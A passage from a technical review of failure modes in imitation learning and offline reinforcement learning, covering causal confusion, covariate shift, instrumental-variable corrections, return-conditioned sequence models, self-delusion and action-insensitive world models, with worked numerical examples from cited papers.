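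It may not be possible to tell from the log alone which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the added input shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two real causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard test checks whether an input still helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. Both real causes nearly failed this test, with 0.01 and 0.02 bits, because the previous state and action fully determine the car's position and speed. The test also fails on image features that stay constant through an episode, for the same reason.

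Wen and colleagues tested whether cloned policies copy the previous action even when it is not one of their inputs. For six simulated robots, they hid velocities and outside forces and gave each policy the two latest observations of the joint positions. They trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its last nine actions. If a cloned policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's, and they were for all six robots, with an error 8 times smaller for Hopper and 38 times smaller for Humanoid. The policies whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its knee kept repeating the same movement, and some cloned policies for the running robot HalfCheetah never got it moving.

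Even so, adding history raised the reward on five of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, the reward rose from −38 to 820, compared with 1,336 for the expert. Discarding the history would therefore have stopped the copying but also removed information that these robots needed.

### Cars that stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found the same failure in CARLA with policies that saw one image, the car's current speed and a route command. In the demonstrations, a stationary car nearly always remains stationary at the next moment, so the policy can learn to apply no throttle at low speed. They call this the inertia problem, and counted it as the cause of a failed episode if the car stood still without trying to accelerate for at least the last eight seconds before the timeout.

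They trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, and the share of episodes that failed this way grew with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours drove best. The extra hours were mostly ordinary driving in the same town, so they strengthened the link between standing still and staying still without adding much variety.

Codevilla and colleagues partly fixed this problem by training the network that processes the image to predict the car's speed as well as the controls. This encourages the network to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as a clear road. In a new town and new weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still got stuck.

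Imitation policies can stay stopped too long even without a speed input. The driving policy in *TransFuser* (2022) had none, yet it completed much more of its routes when the controller made it creep forward after long stops. *TransFuser* suggests an imbalance in the training data as a possible reason. Adding speed as an input sharply lowered the overall driving score, and creeping did not make up for the loss.

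### Confounding or covariate shift

De Haan and colleagues explain causal confusion by treating the previous state and action as a confounder that influences both the present inputs and the expert's next action. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, object that the policy in these experiments can see everything the expert reacted to, so nothing hidden links state and action. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, which is distribution shift in the inputs a policy receives. The policy's own actions drive the shift, because one mistaken brake becomes an input that favors the next. (Some sequence models add a further mistake by treating their own past actions as evidence.)

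In the traffic light example, let the state consist of the light and the previous action. The state with a green light and a previous brake makes up 1 of the driver's 20 steps but 10 of the copying policy's 20, a ratio of 10. Spencer and colleagues prove that if this ratio is at most C in every state, a cloned policy with error rate ε on the log makes at most HCε mistakes in H steps. With H = 20, C = 10 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 10 mistakes, which equals the number of green steps at which the car fails to start.

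The ALICE method is meant to correct the shift by weighting each recorded step by this ratio. The one step where the driver pulls away then counts ten times, and the nine later steps count zero times because the copying policy never reaches them. Copying is now wrong on half of the weighted data, so training no longer favors it. ALICE needs a simulator to measure where the policy goes, but it doesn't need more answers from the expert. It can't help if the policy reaches states that the expert never visited, because those states have no recorded steps to weight.

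The two accounts predict different results as demonstrations accumulate. If the log contains everything the expert reacted to and covers the rare combinations, and the network can represent the expert's policy, cloning should eventually recover that policy. If a hidden cause links state and action, the error should persist with any amount of data. Some of De Haan and colleagues' policies caught up after many more demonstrations, which fits Spencer and colleagues' account. Others never caught up, but that doesn't refute the account, because the number of demonstrations was finite. Spencer and colleagues also report reasonable results after repeating such experiments with better optimization and different networks. On standard tasks with 25 expert trajectories, plain cloning scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487.

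Codevilla and colleagues found that training on more data led to more stuck cars. This result isn't evidence against this account, because their experiment didn't meet the account's conditions. Their demonstrator was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, including those the camera couldn't see.

A more direct test is to place the expert in a chosen state and compare the expert's response with the logged actions for that state. A systematic difference would indicate a confounder. Changing only the policy's inputs can't distinguish the two accounts, because under both the policy relies on its previous action. Spencer and colleagues have the better argument about de Haan and colleagues' experiments, although the confounder is real in some other logs.

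### Wind on a recorded pilot

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, give the example of a pilot who tries to fly a small drone straight in gusty wind. The log records the drone's actual movement, which combines the pilot's intention with the wind. If each gust u lasts two steps, then

a_t = π_E(s_t) + u_t + u_{t−1},

s_t = T(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), where a_{t−1} = π_E(s_{t−1}) + u_{t−1} + u_{t−2}.

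Here π_E is the pilot's policy and T gives the next state. The gust u_{t−1} appears in both lines because it pushed the drone to its present position and is still pushing it. In the log, a drone on the left therefore tends to be moving further left than the pilot intended, so a cloned policy learns part of the wind's push as if it were the pilot's choice.

A simple case shows the size of the effect. Let s be the drone's distance from the intended line and a its sideways movement, so that s_t = s_{t−1} + a_{t−1}. The pilot tries to remove half of the deviation at each step, so π_E(s) = −0.5s, and the gusts are independent with variance 1. The position then has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the gust that is still blowing. Fitting a line to the recorded movements gives a slope of

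−0.5 + Cov(s_t, u_{t−1}) / Var(s_t) = −0.5 + 1/4 = −0.25.

The clone corrects only half as strongly as the pilot. In the same wind, the variance of its position is 8 instead of 4. With data from more flights, the estimated slope would be more precise but still wrong.

Swamy and colleagues correct this with an instrumental variable, a tool from econometrics. An instrument is a quantity that shifts the input but has no connection with the hidden noise. They use the previous state, s_{t−1}. In the drone example, the correct slope is

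Cov(s_{t−1}, a_t) / Cov(s_{t−1}, s_t) = −1.5 / 3 = −0.5.

This works because the gusts that affect a_t, namely u_t and u_{t−1}, came too late to influence s_{t−1}. The previous state must meet three conditions:

- It is independent of the noise in the current action.
- It affects the current action only through the current state.
- It helps predict the current state.

Swamy and colleagues also assume that the noise is added to the pilot's action. Without this assumption, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the pilot's policy.

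For nonlinear policies, a_t − π(s_t) must average zero among all steps with the same previous state. DoubIL, one of the paper's two algorithms, first trains a policy by ordinary behavior cloning, which also picks up the effect of the wind on the pilot's actions. It then uses this policy in a simulator to generate a new current state from each previous state, and trains a second policy to predict the recorded action from the simulated state. Because the simulated state contains fresh noise, it is no longer affected by the same gust as the recorded action. The other algorithm, ResiduIL, needs no simulator. It trains a second network to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, while the policy learns to remove the predictable errors. In simulated running tasks with artificial noise of this kind, both algorithms nearly matched the expert when they had enough data, and behavior cloning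 did clearly worse.

Comparing the corrected policy with an ordinary clone also tests for confounding. With enough data, the difference between their actions in a state estimates the average noise in that state. In the drone example this difference is 0.25s, so the wind biases the clone most when the drone is far from the line.

Longer-lasting noise makes the problem harder. If a gust lasts ten steps, the instrument has to come from before the gust began, and older states usually predict the present one less well. Swamy and colleagues' bound on the loss of reward grows as the instrument weakens. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) extends the approach to noise whose effect ends after k steps, using the trajectory up to k steps ago as the instrument. This requires a reliable upper limit on how long the noise lasts, because if k is too small,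 the instrument is still affected by the gust.

The pilot may also react to something missing from the log, such as the sound of a straining motor. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats such signals separately from noise that neither the pilot nor the learner observes. The flight history can contain clues to what the pilot heard, so the method uses it both as an input to the policy and as an instrument. The algorithm outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated tasks that included MuJoCo robots. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) also allows noise that lasts several steps, and adds a test for finding a valid instrument in the data.

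### Repairs for copying

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, gives the smaller error bound, Hε, because the learner receives correct actions for the states it reaches. After each run, the program adds these examples to the log and retrains the policy. In the traffic light example, the first round adds ten steps at which the car has been braking and the expert says to accelerate. Copying the previous action is then correct on only 29 of 40 examples, or 72.5 percent, so the policy that misreads one frame in ten scores higher.

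DAgger takes up the expert's time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, it scored 701 on the two-legged robot Walker2d after 100 queries and 2,170 after 1,000, close to the expert's 2,428. On Humanoid, it reached only 812 after 500,000 queries, far below the expert's 4,963. De Haan and colleagues reduce the number of queries by training one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, then searching for the right subset to ignore. They test subsets by asking the expert about the states where the resulting policies disagree most, or by running the policies and comparing total reward. Running the policies took tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper. Both tests need inputs that separate the relevant quantities, and neither can be done with a fixed log alone.

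Wen and colleagues' own fix uses only the logged data. One network compresses the recent observations, an adversary is trained to recover the previous action from the result, and the first network is trained to prevent that recovery. Removing all information about the previous action would make the policy worse, because that action usually equals the correct next one. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the first network has to remove only what the previous action adds to it. On Hopper, the full method raised the reward from the plain clone's 293 to 1,086, while the expert scored 1,780. A version with the adversary but without an extra compression penalty scored 683, more than twice the plain clone's reward, although its error in predicting the expert's actions was about ten times larger.

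The adversary worked less well with camera images. Chuang and colleagues instead trained a memory network on the history to predict the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. The previous action helps little with this prediction, so the network is less likely to store it. A separate policy network combines the memory with the current image, and training it can't change the memory network. They compared the methods in CARLA without a speed input, on 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather. The table gives the number of successful episodes out of 100 in the training town, averaged over three trained policies.

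| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Image history | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| History with random parts left out in training | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| History with Wen and colleagues' adversary | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| History with more weight on sudden action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Predicting action changes | 78.1 | 52.0 |

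To check that the gain came from less copying, Chuang and colleagues replaced every past frame with the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. They did this only where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to drive on. The plain history policy switched to stopping in 41 percent of these cases, and the policy trained on action changes did so in 16 percent. Policies that used the memory network without the current image failed every episode.

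### When copying is part of the exact answer

In a recent robotics case, more data, the usual remedy, did not readily solve the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large pretrained robot policy fixed. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over, and a small network learns a correction to add to the large policy's action. The training label is the person's action minus the large policy's action.

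A small network trained to correct a large policy's actions can learn to cancel them if it receives them as input. For example, if the large policy proposes moving 10 mm to the right and the person moves 4 mm, the label for the correction is −6 mm. If the proposal is 2 mm and the person again moves 4 mm, the label is +2 mm. The small network can fit both labels by outputting 4 minus the proposal. Adding the proposal back then gives 4 mm in both cases, so the result no longer depends on the large policy. The small network therefore has to learn the person's whole action from the images, using only a few takeovers.

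Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, learning this correction has exactly the same solutions as cloning the person from scratch. Subtracting the proposal reproduces part of every label exactly, so no example can count against copying it, whereas examples of the driver changing action do count against copying in the traffic light case. More takeovers could still teach the small network to act well by itself, but they would not make it build on the large policy.

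The remedy is to withhold the proposed action from the small correction network and give it the size of the proposed movement, the images and the robot's position. On a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the large policy alone succeeded in 57.5 percent of trials. Adding a correction network that saw the proposed action lowered success to 40.0 percent, while adding one that did not see it raised success to 95.0 percent. On a real robot that plugged connectors into sockets, training the correction network on two hours of human takeovers raised success from 3 of 30 attempts to 16. Retraining the large policy on two hours of takeovers with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which the person decides when to step in, raised it to 6.

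## Sequence models that misread luck and their own actions

Behavior cloning reproduces the operator's good and bad episodes in the proportion they appear in the log. One way to get more good episodes is to train the network with each episode's eventual return as an extra input. When the network is used, a person sets this input to a high value, and the network predicts what the operator did in episodes with returns that high. But an episode can end well because the operator acted well, because of luck, or because the operator knew something that isn't in the log.

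### Asking for a return

*Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced the best-known policy of this kind. The method turns each recorded episode into a sequence that lists, for every step, the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that step to the end), the state and the action. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns to predict each action from the sequence so far. At test time, the user sets a target return, say 90. The network outputs an action, the robot executes it, and the program subtracts the reward from the target, so a reward of 3 leaves a target of 87. Training never takes a maximum over estimated values, so it avoids the extrapolation error that affects Q-learning.

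The transformer seems to matter less than the requested return it takes as an extra input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes work by Emmons and colleagues in which a small network, given only the current state and the requested return, matched Decision Transformer on most D4RL locomotion datasets. Researchers call this family of methods return-conditioned supervised learning.

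### What the request selects

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy that such training approaches with unlimited data. Let β(a | s) be the behavior policy and g the requested return. By Bayes' rule,

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s).

P(g | s, a) is the share of recorded episodes with action a in state s that went on to earn g. The denominator is the same for every action, so the policy weights each action by the operator's probability of choosing it in s, multiplied by how often a return of exactly g followed. The formula doesn't include the average return after the action.

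Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, and the operator chose them equally often. If someone asks for a return of 1, the factor P(g | s, a) is 0 for the first action and 0.01 for the second. The policy then always takes the second action and gets an average return of 0.01. Asking for 0.99 would fix this, but someone would have to know the rewards already to choose that target.

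In the gambling example from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022), even requesting the right return fails. The log contains three actions, each chosen a third of the time. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 or loses 6 with equal probability, for an average of −2.5. The third is a gamble that loses about 5 on average. The best policy always takes the first action and earns 1, so 1 is the natural return to request.

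In 300 episodes, the safe action produces a return of 1 about 100 times, and the −2.5 machine does so about 50 times. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore plays that machine once for every two safe choices, and its average return is at best (2 × 1 − 2.5) / 3 = −0.17. Any returns of 1 from the worse machine would lower this further. Asking for more than 1 can't help, because the safe action never returns more than 1.

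With 3 million episodes, the counts are about 1,000,000 and 500,000, and the policy is the same because the machine really does pay 1 half the time. More tries would expose an action that looked good only by chance in a small sample. The network's prediction is also correct, since a third of the episodes that ended with 1 on these two actions came from the machine. The error is using that share to choose an action. A method that estimates values would average the machine's wins and losses, get −2.5, and take the safe action.

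A related approach, control as inference, makes the same error. It attaches a success signal to each step, with a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward, and asks which actions are likely if every signal is positive. The survey explains that solving this exactly makes the policy seek risk, because the calculation also assumes that random events turned out favorably. In the simplest version, a gamble is worth the logarithm of the average of exp(reward), so the machine with an average reward of −2.5 is worth log(½e¹ + ½e⁻⁶), or about 0.31. The standard correction keeps the environment's true probabilities fixed and lets only the actions depend on success.

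### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues' fix follows the same principle. They prove that a policy conditioned on an outcome reliably achieves it only if the outcome gives no information about the environment's random steps beyond what the history and action already give. The outcome "the agent played the machine" meets this condition, but a return of 1 from the machine does not, because it reveals that the machine paid out.

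Their method, ESPER, learns outcomes of the second kind. One network sorts trajectories into clusters. A second predicts actions from the state and the cluster, so the clusters must reflect what the agent did. A third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster, and the first network learns to make the cluster useless for that prediction. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of its cluster and trains a return-conditioned policy on the new labels. In the gambling example, the clusters separate the three actions, with average returns of 1, −2.5 and about −5, so a request for a return of 1 now matches only the safe action.

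Besides the gambling task, Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, and on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random. In every task, ESPER's average return was closer to the requested return than that of ordinary return conditioning. Its best performance also exceeded that of the value-based methods they tested.

Other fixes also replace the label. *ACT* (2023) uses the estimated advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average behavior in that state. In its cliff-walking example, an agent earns 10 for reaching a treasure and loses 1 for each move that doesn't reach it. The shortest path has the highest recorded returns, so Decision Transformer takes it even though it is risky. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) relabels recorded games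 against an opponent, using value estimates designed to be stable when transitions are random. These fixes need to estimate an average, which return conditioning originally let researchers avoid.

### Nearly deterministic tasks

If actions have predictable results, a high return is good evidence of good actions. Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a number on how predictable the results have to be. Let ε be the largest probability that an action has something other than its usual result, and α the share of recorded episodes that earned the requested return. For rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes of H steps, the policy's average return falls short of the request by at most

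ε (1/α + 2) H².

When ε is 0, requesting the best possible return produces the best policy, provided some recorded episodes achieved that return. A small ε doesn't guarantee a good policy if α is also small. Suppose a good action yields a return of 1 with probability 0.99 and a bad one does so with probability 0.01, but the operator chose the good action only 1 percent of the time. Returns of 1 then make up 1.98 percent of the log, half from each action. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes each action half the time and averages 0.5. This is 0.5 below the requested return, close to the bound of 0.01 × (1/0.0198 + 2), or about 0.53.

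The rarity of good episodes can cause trouble even when ε is 0. In another of their examples, the better first action leads to a state where one action gives a reward of 1 per step, but the operator takes that action only a tenth of the time. The worse first action leads to a state where the rewarded action gives 0.5 per step and the operator takes it half the time. A return of 5 requires five one-in-ten choices on the better route, with a combined probability of 1 in 100,000, and ten one-in-two choices on the worse route, with a combined probability of 1 in 1,024. A policy asked for a return of 5 therefore almost always starts with the worse action. The policy selects the better action only when asked for more than H/2, the maximum return on the worse route, and the number of episodes needed to observe such a return grows as 10^(H/2). Q-learning avoids this problem because it can combine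 single steps from different episodes.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a closely related failure they call predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model chooses its present action as if a less capable player would choose the later ones. In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. If the logged players choose at random, an opening diamond leads to a win in 1/8 of all games and an opening heart in 1/4. A model asked to win therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, although after that opening it would play two more diamonds and win for certain.

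Douglas and colleagues' remedy is to let the policy play, keep the games it wins, and retrain it on them. In the card game, the probability of an opening diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They prove that the process approaches an optimal policy if the task is finite, every action starts with a nonzero probability, and the only reward is a win at the end. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, a transformer conditioned on winning averaged 0.71 when it moved first, counting a draw as half a win. After two rounds of retraining on its own games, it averaged 0.83. This remedy needs new games, which a purely offline learner can't play.

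Recent tests show that some models barely respond to the requested return. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested a range of returns from several variants of Decision Transformer on D4RL tasks. The returns the models earned often differed widely from those requested, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the earned returns hardly changed with the request. Luck can't explain much of this, because the simulated physics is deterministic. Their fix trains a Q-function and adds a penalty whenever a higher request produces an action with a lower estimated value. Using a Q-function brings back errors in estimated values, but the penalty applies only when the values are in the wrong order, so an estimate that is too high everywhere does no harm.

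In the survey's simulation of a retailer pricing perishable stock, the requested return also made little difference. Two return-conditioned policies earned 97.0 and 96.3 percent of the best possible return, and plain cloning earned 96.8 percent. Cloning's result means the logged prices were already close to optimal, which left little room for improvement.

### When a model treats its own action as evidence

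Requesting a return of 1 from the gambling machine means assuming that the machine will pay. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues point out in *Shaking the foundations* (2021) that choosing a target is itself an action, and that using it as evidence gives false information about the world. They show that a sequence model can make the same mistake with each action it generates, even if nobody requests a return.

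In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The log records which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on this log correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

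Now the model chooses a box itself. It has no information about the prize, so its probability q of picking box 1 doesn't depend on where the prize is. The table compares two ways to update the probability that the prize is in box 1.

| | Conditional update, given a = 1 | Interventional update, given do(a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening box 1 if it holds the prize | 1 | q |
| Probability of opening box 1 if it holds the frog | 0 | q |
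| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1 | (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½ |
| Predicted probability of finding the prize | 1 | ½ |

The conditional update is right when the expert opens the box, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. It is wrong when the model opens it, but an ordinary sequence model makes the same prediction in both cases because the recorded action looks the same. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. A model should learn from the results of its own actions but not treat its choice of those actions as evidence.

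Observed rewards don't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot-machine arms, with an expert who pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each other arm 10 percent. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The loss cuts the odds that arm 3 is the best, relative to any other arm, to a third. But a model that treats its own pull as an expert's choice also multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double. The probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 20 to 33 percent, whereas the interventional update lowers it to 8 percent.

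Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of 20 pulls for each update. With the conditional update, the agent settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of these it pulled that arm 19 times for five payouts. With the interventional update, it chose the best arm at least eight times in the last ten pulls of every run. Six short runs only illustrate the effect, but the doubled odds explain why a model can keep pulling a losing arm.

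Unlike copying the previous action, which can happen even when the policy sees everything the expert saw, this fault arises because the expert knew a fact hidden from the model. A larger network or more demonstrations can't supply that fact. One fix is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact provides the correct action at each step. This resembles DAgger, but it is needed here even if the model predicts the expert's logged actions perfectly.

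A log can't replace this expert. If the model opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the rest of that episode no longer applies. An episode in which the expert opened box 2 can't be used instead, because the prize was probably in a different box in that episode. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about what the expert might have known, and they leave open how to build these assumptions into training.

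### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested a different fix, which replaces the expert with feedback from the environment. In their game, a padlock has 15 two-position switches and opens when all match a secret code. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The switches start in random positions, and a player flips one per turn. The experts in the logged data know the whole code, so they need at most 15 flips.

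A small transformer trained on these games can learn the fixed part of the code but cannot predict the random part. An expert flips one of the last five switches only when it is wrong, so the switch is right afterward. The transformer applies the same inference to its own flips. After making them, it predicts that the lock will open, even though it has not tried most of the 32 possible settings of those five switches.

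To measure this, Douglas and colleagues compared the predicted probability that the lock would open with the true probability, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two agree. They then let the transformer play, marked each game as a success or failure depending on whether the lock opened, and fine-tuned the transformer on these games.

| Transformer | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
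|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Then fine-tuned on its own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

For scale, a model that is certain the lock will open when the true probability is one in four scores log 4, or 1.3863. Fine-tuning made the transformer's predictions much more accurate, reducing the measure by a factor of almost eight, but it did not improve the search for the code and hardly changed how many locks the transformer opened. Setting the other ten switches and then flipping the five unknown ones once each tries 6 of the 32 possible settings and would open about 19 percent of locks. Both versions of the transformer opened slightly fewer. The expert games were still valuable, since the transformer trained on random play almost never opened the lock.

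The repair works because the transformer's flips are independent of the secret code, so the new games show how often such flips succeed. In the two-box example, a model that opens boxes at random finds the frog half the time, and retraining teaches it that its probability of success is ½. The outcomes have to come from the real task. Ortega and colleagues warn that simply adding a language model's own text to its training data will confirm the model's mistakes.

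### When hidden knowledge is harmless, and larger models

Like other confounding, self-delusion can't occur if the model observes everything relevant that the expert used. It is also small when the observations nearly reveal the hidden fact. If the model is 99 percent certain from the croaking that the frog is in box 2, and it opens box 1, the conditional update predicts the prize with probability 1 and the interventional update with probability 0.99. Return conditioning, by contrast, is safe when results are nearly deterministic and the log contains enough episodes with the requested return. A hidden fact can make results random from the model's perspective, since the contents of a box are fixed before anyone opens it but a model that can't observe them finds the prize only by luck.

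For language models, the hidden knowledge is what the writers of the training text knew. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". A person who writes that name usually has a reason, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and build further claims on it. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training assistants on their own outputs with feedback reduces this problem, but their experiments used only small transformers and left full-scale language models for later work.

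In a more recent experiment on a larger model, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model, move through a text grid with a key and a locked door. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the model's reasoning from another decision and forced it to choose, its action followed the inserted reasoning. A model that follows text from the wrong situation could plausibly be misled by its own guesses.

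However, the model did more than repeat actions it had already written down. Okcu and colleagues interrupted its reasoning at many points and measured the probability that it would choose the action it eventually took. That probability rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The rise was almost the same when they counted only points before the reasoning had proposed any action. The model could also see the whole grid and whether it held the key, so its actions couldn't create false evidence about a hidden fact. A direct test of self-delusion would hide a fact that experts had used, then compare the model's predictions after it chose an action with its predictions after an expert chose the same action.

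## World models that predict the usual behavior instead of the effect of an action

A world model can make too little use of the action it receives as input, which is the opposite of the mistake a sequence model makes when it infers too much from its own action by treating it as evidence. If the behavior policy nearly always takes the same action in a given state, the state alone predicts what comes next almost as well as the state and action together. The model may then predict what usually happened in that state, whichever action a planner proposes.

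### How the action drops out

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trace this failure to the way a log mixes actions. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true transition probabilities and π(a | s) the behavior policy. If we ignore the recorded actions, the next states in the log follow the average

T_π(s′ | s) = sum over all a of T(s′ | s, a) · π(a | s).

A model trained to predict the next state from the state and action should learn T. But in states where π almost always chooses the same action, the model can output T_π for every action and still fit nearly all the recorded steps, because T_π almost equals T for the usual action.

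Suppose an agent moves along a line. The action +1 moves it one step right, and −1 moves it one step left. In the log it steps right with probability 0.98, so its average movement is 0.96. A model that ignores the action and minimizes squared error therefore always predicts a movement of 0.96. Its mean squared error on the log is

0.98 × (1 − 0.96)² + 0.02 × (−1 − 0.96)² = 0.078.

When a planner steps left, the squared error is 1.96² = 3.84, which is 49 times as large. After ten steps left, the agent is at −10, but the model predicts +9.6. It also predicts +9.6 for every other sequence of ten steps, so the planner has no basis for choosing among them.

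A model that used the action would have no error, but its average squared error on the log would be only 0.078 lower than that of a model that ignored the action. Other influences on training can outweigh such a small advantage. Suppose the model predicts a movement of b · a + c, and training adds a penalty k · b² to the average squared error to discourage large weights. The best b is then V / (V + k), where V is the variance of the logged actions, here 0.078. If k is also 0.078, b is 0.5, and the model predicts that a step left leaves the agent almost where it was. If the behavior policy had chosen both directions equally often, V would be 1, and the same penalty would give b = 0.93. Logging more steps from the original policy would not change V or b.

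The error from ignoring the action can also be measured in bits. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that a predictor without access to the chosen action has a minimum error equal to the mutual information between action and outcome, given the history, with actions drawn from the test distribution. If a planner on the line tries both directions equally often, this minimum is 1 bit per step. A predictor fitted to the log has a higher error, 2.84 bits, because it gives left moves a probability of only 2 percent. On the log itself, its error is only 0.14 bits. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) similarly proves that the mutual information in a dataset caps how much of the actions' influence a model can explain. Researchers can therefore estimate this cap before training.

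### Why a good fit cannot settle the matter

If the logged agent always steps right, a world model can ignore the action and still have zero error on the log. The log contains no steps left, so it can't show what one would do.

*On the Capability Separation* proves that an action missing from the log, as on the line, and a hidden cause, like the weight of the blocks, can each leave the effects of actions undetermined. The paper also constructs a two-action case in which no learner restricted to the log can avoid a worst-case loss, but a single informative trial removes it. On the line, one step left would be such a trial.

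A log can also be ambiguous about which input matters. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, give the example of a car model trained on rainy days, which predicts that the car will slow down when the wipers are on. To put numbers on this, suppose that pressing the brake slows the car by 2 units, and that in the log the driver brakes exactly when the wipers are on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, these three formulas fit the log equally well:

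- slowdown = 2 × brake
- slowdown = 1 × brake + 1 × wipers
- slowdown = 2 × wipers

On a dry day with the brake on and the wipers off, the three formulas predict slowdowns of 2, 1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues prove the general linear case, in which weight can move from a real cause to a correlated input without changing the average prediction. A penalty on squared weights would favor the second formula, which splits the weight between brake and wipers, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Getting the first formula, which puts all the weight on the brake, requires either data in which brake and wipers vary separately or an assumption that doesn't come from the log.

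### AnyGoal: familiar parts in new combinations

AnyGoal tests world models on new goals that require familiar states and actions in unfamiliar combinations. Nam and colleagues train each model only on logs from a base task, then test it on eight variants with the same physics, each with 400 recorded episodes.

| Base task | Free-space variant | Contact-rich variants |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: pass through a narrow gap to a target | TR-Route: follow a triangular route | None |
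| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into a marked pose | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the mark, facing the opposite way; Antigoal: push the block away from the mark |
| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot | Avoid-Peg: move around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

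In Push-T, an agent far from the block nearly always moves toward it. Avoid-T contains the same positions and movements but pairs them differently.

Three checks test whether a variant's values for each factor, such as the agent's position or the block's angle, resemble those in the base log. First, at least 99 percent of the values must lie within the log's range, though this check does not apply to angles that wrap around. Second, for at least 95 percent of the values, the distance from the log's average, scaled by the log's spread, must be no greater than the 99th percentile for logged values. Third, at least 95 percent must lie where the log's density is at or above the 1st percentile of the densities at logged points. Every factor passed. A fourth test estimates the base log's density around each full combination of state and action, and combinations with low density count as rare.

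These checks don't guarantee that a task involves no new physics. Cube-Diagonal passes because the cube's orientation and the gripper's angle are each familiar, but together they produce a kind of grip that isn't in the log. The fourth test also requires estimating density in up to 33 dimensions, where such estimates are coarse.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. LeWorldModel and Sensorimotor World Model learn a compact representation, called a latent, and predict the next latent instead of the next image. DINO-WM also predicts the next latent, but uses a fixed, pretrained image encoder. DriftWorld and IRASim generate future video. The study also tested three predictors that receive the true positions and angles from the simulator, so they don't have to interpret images.

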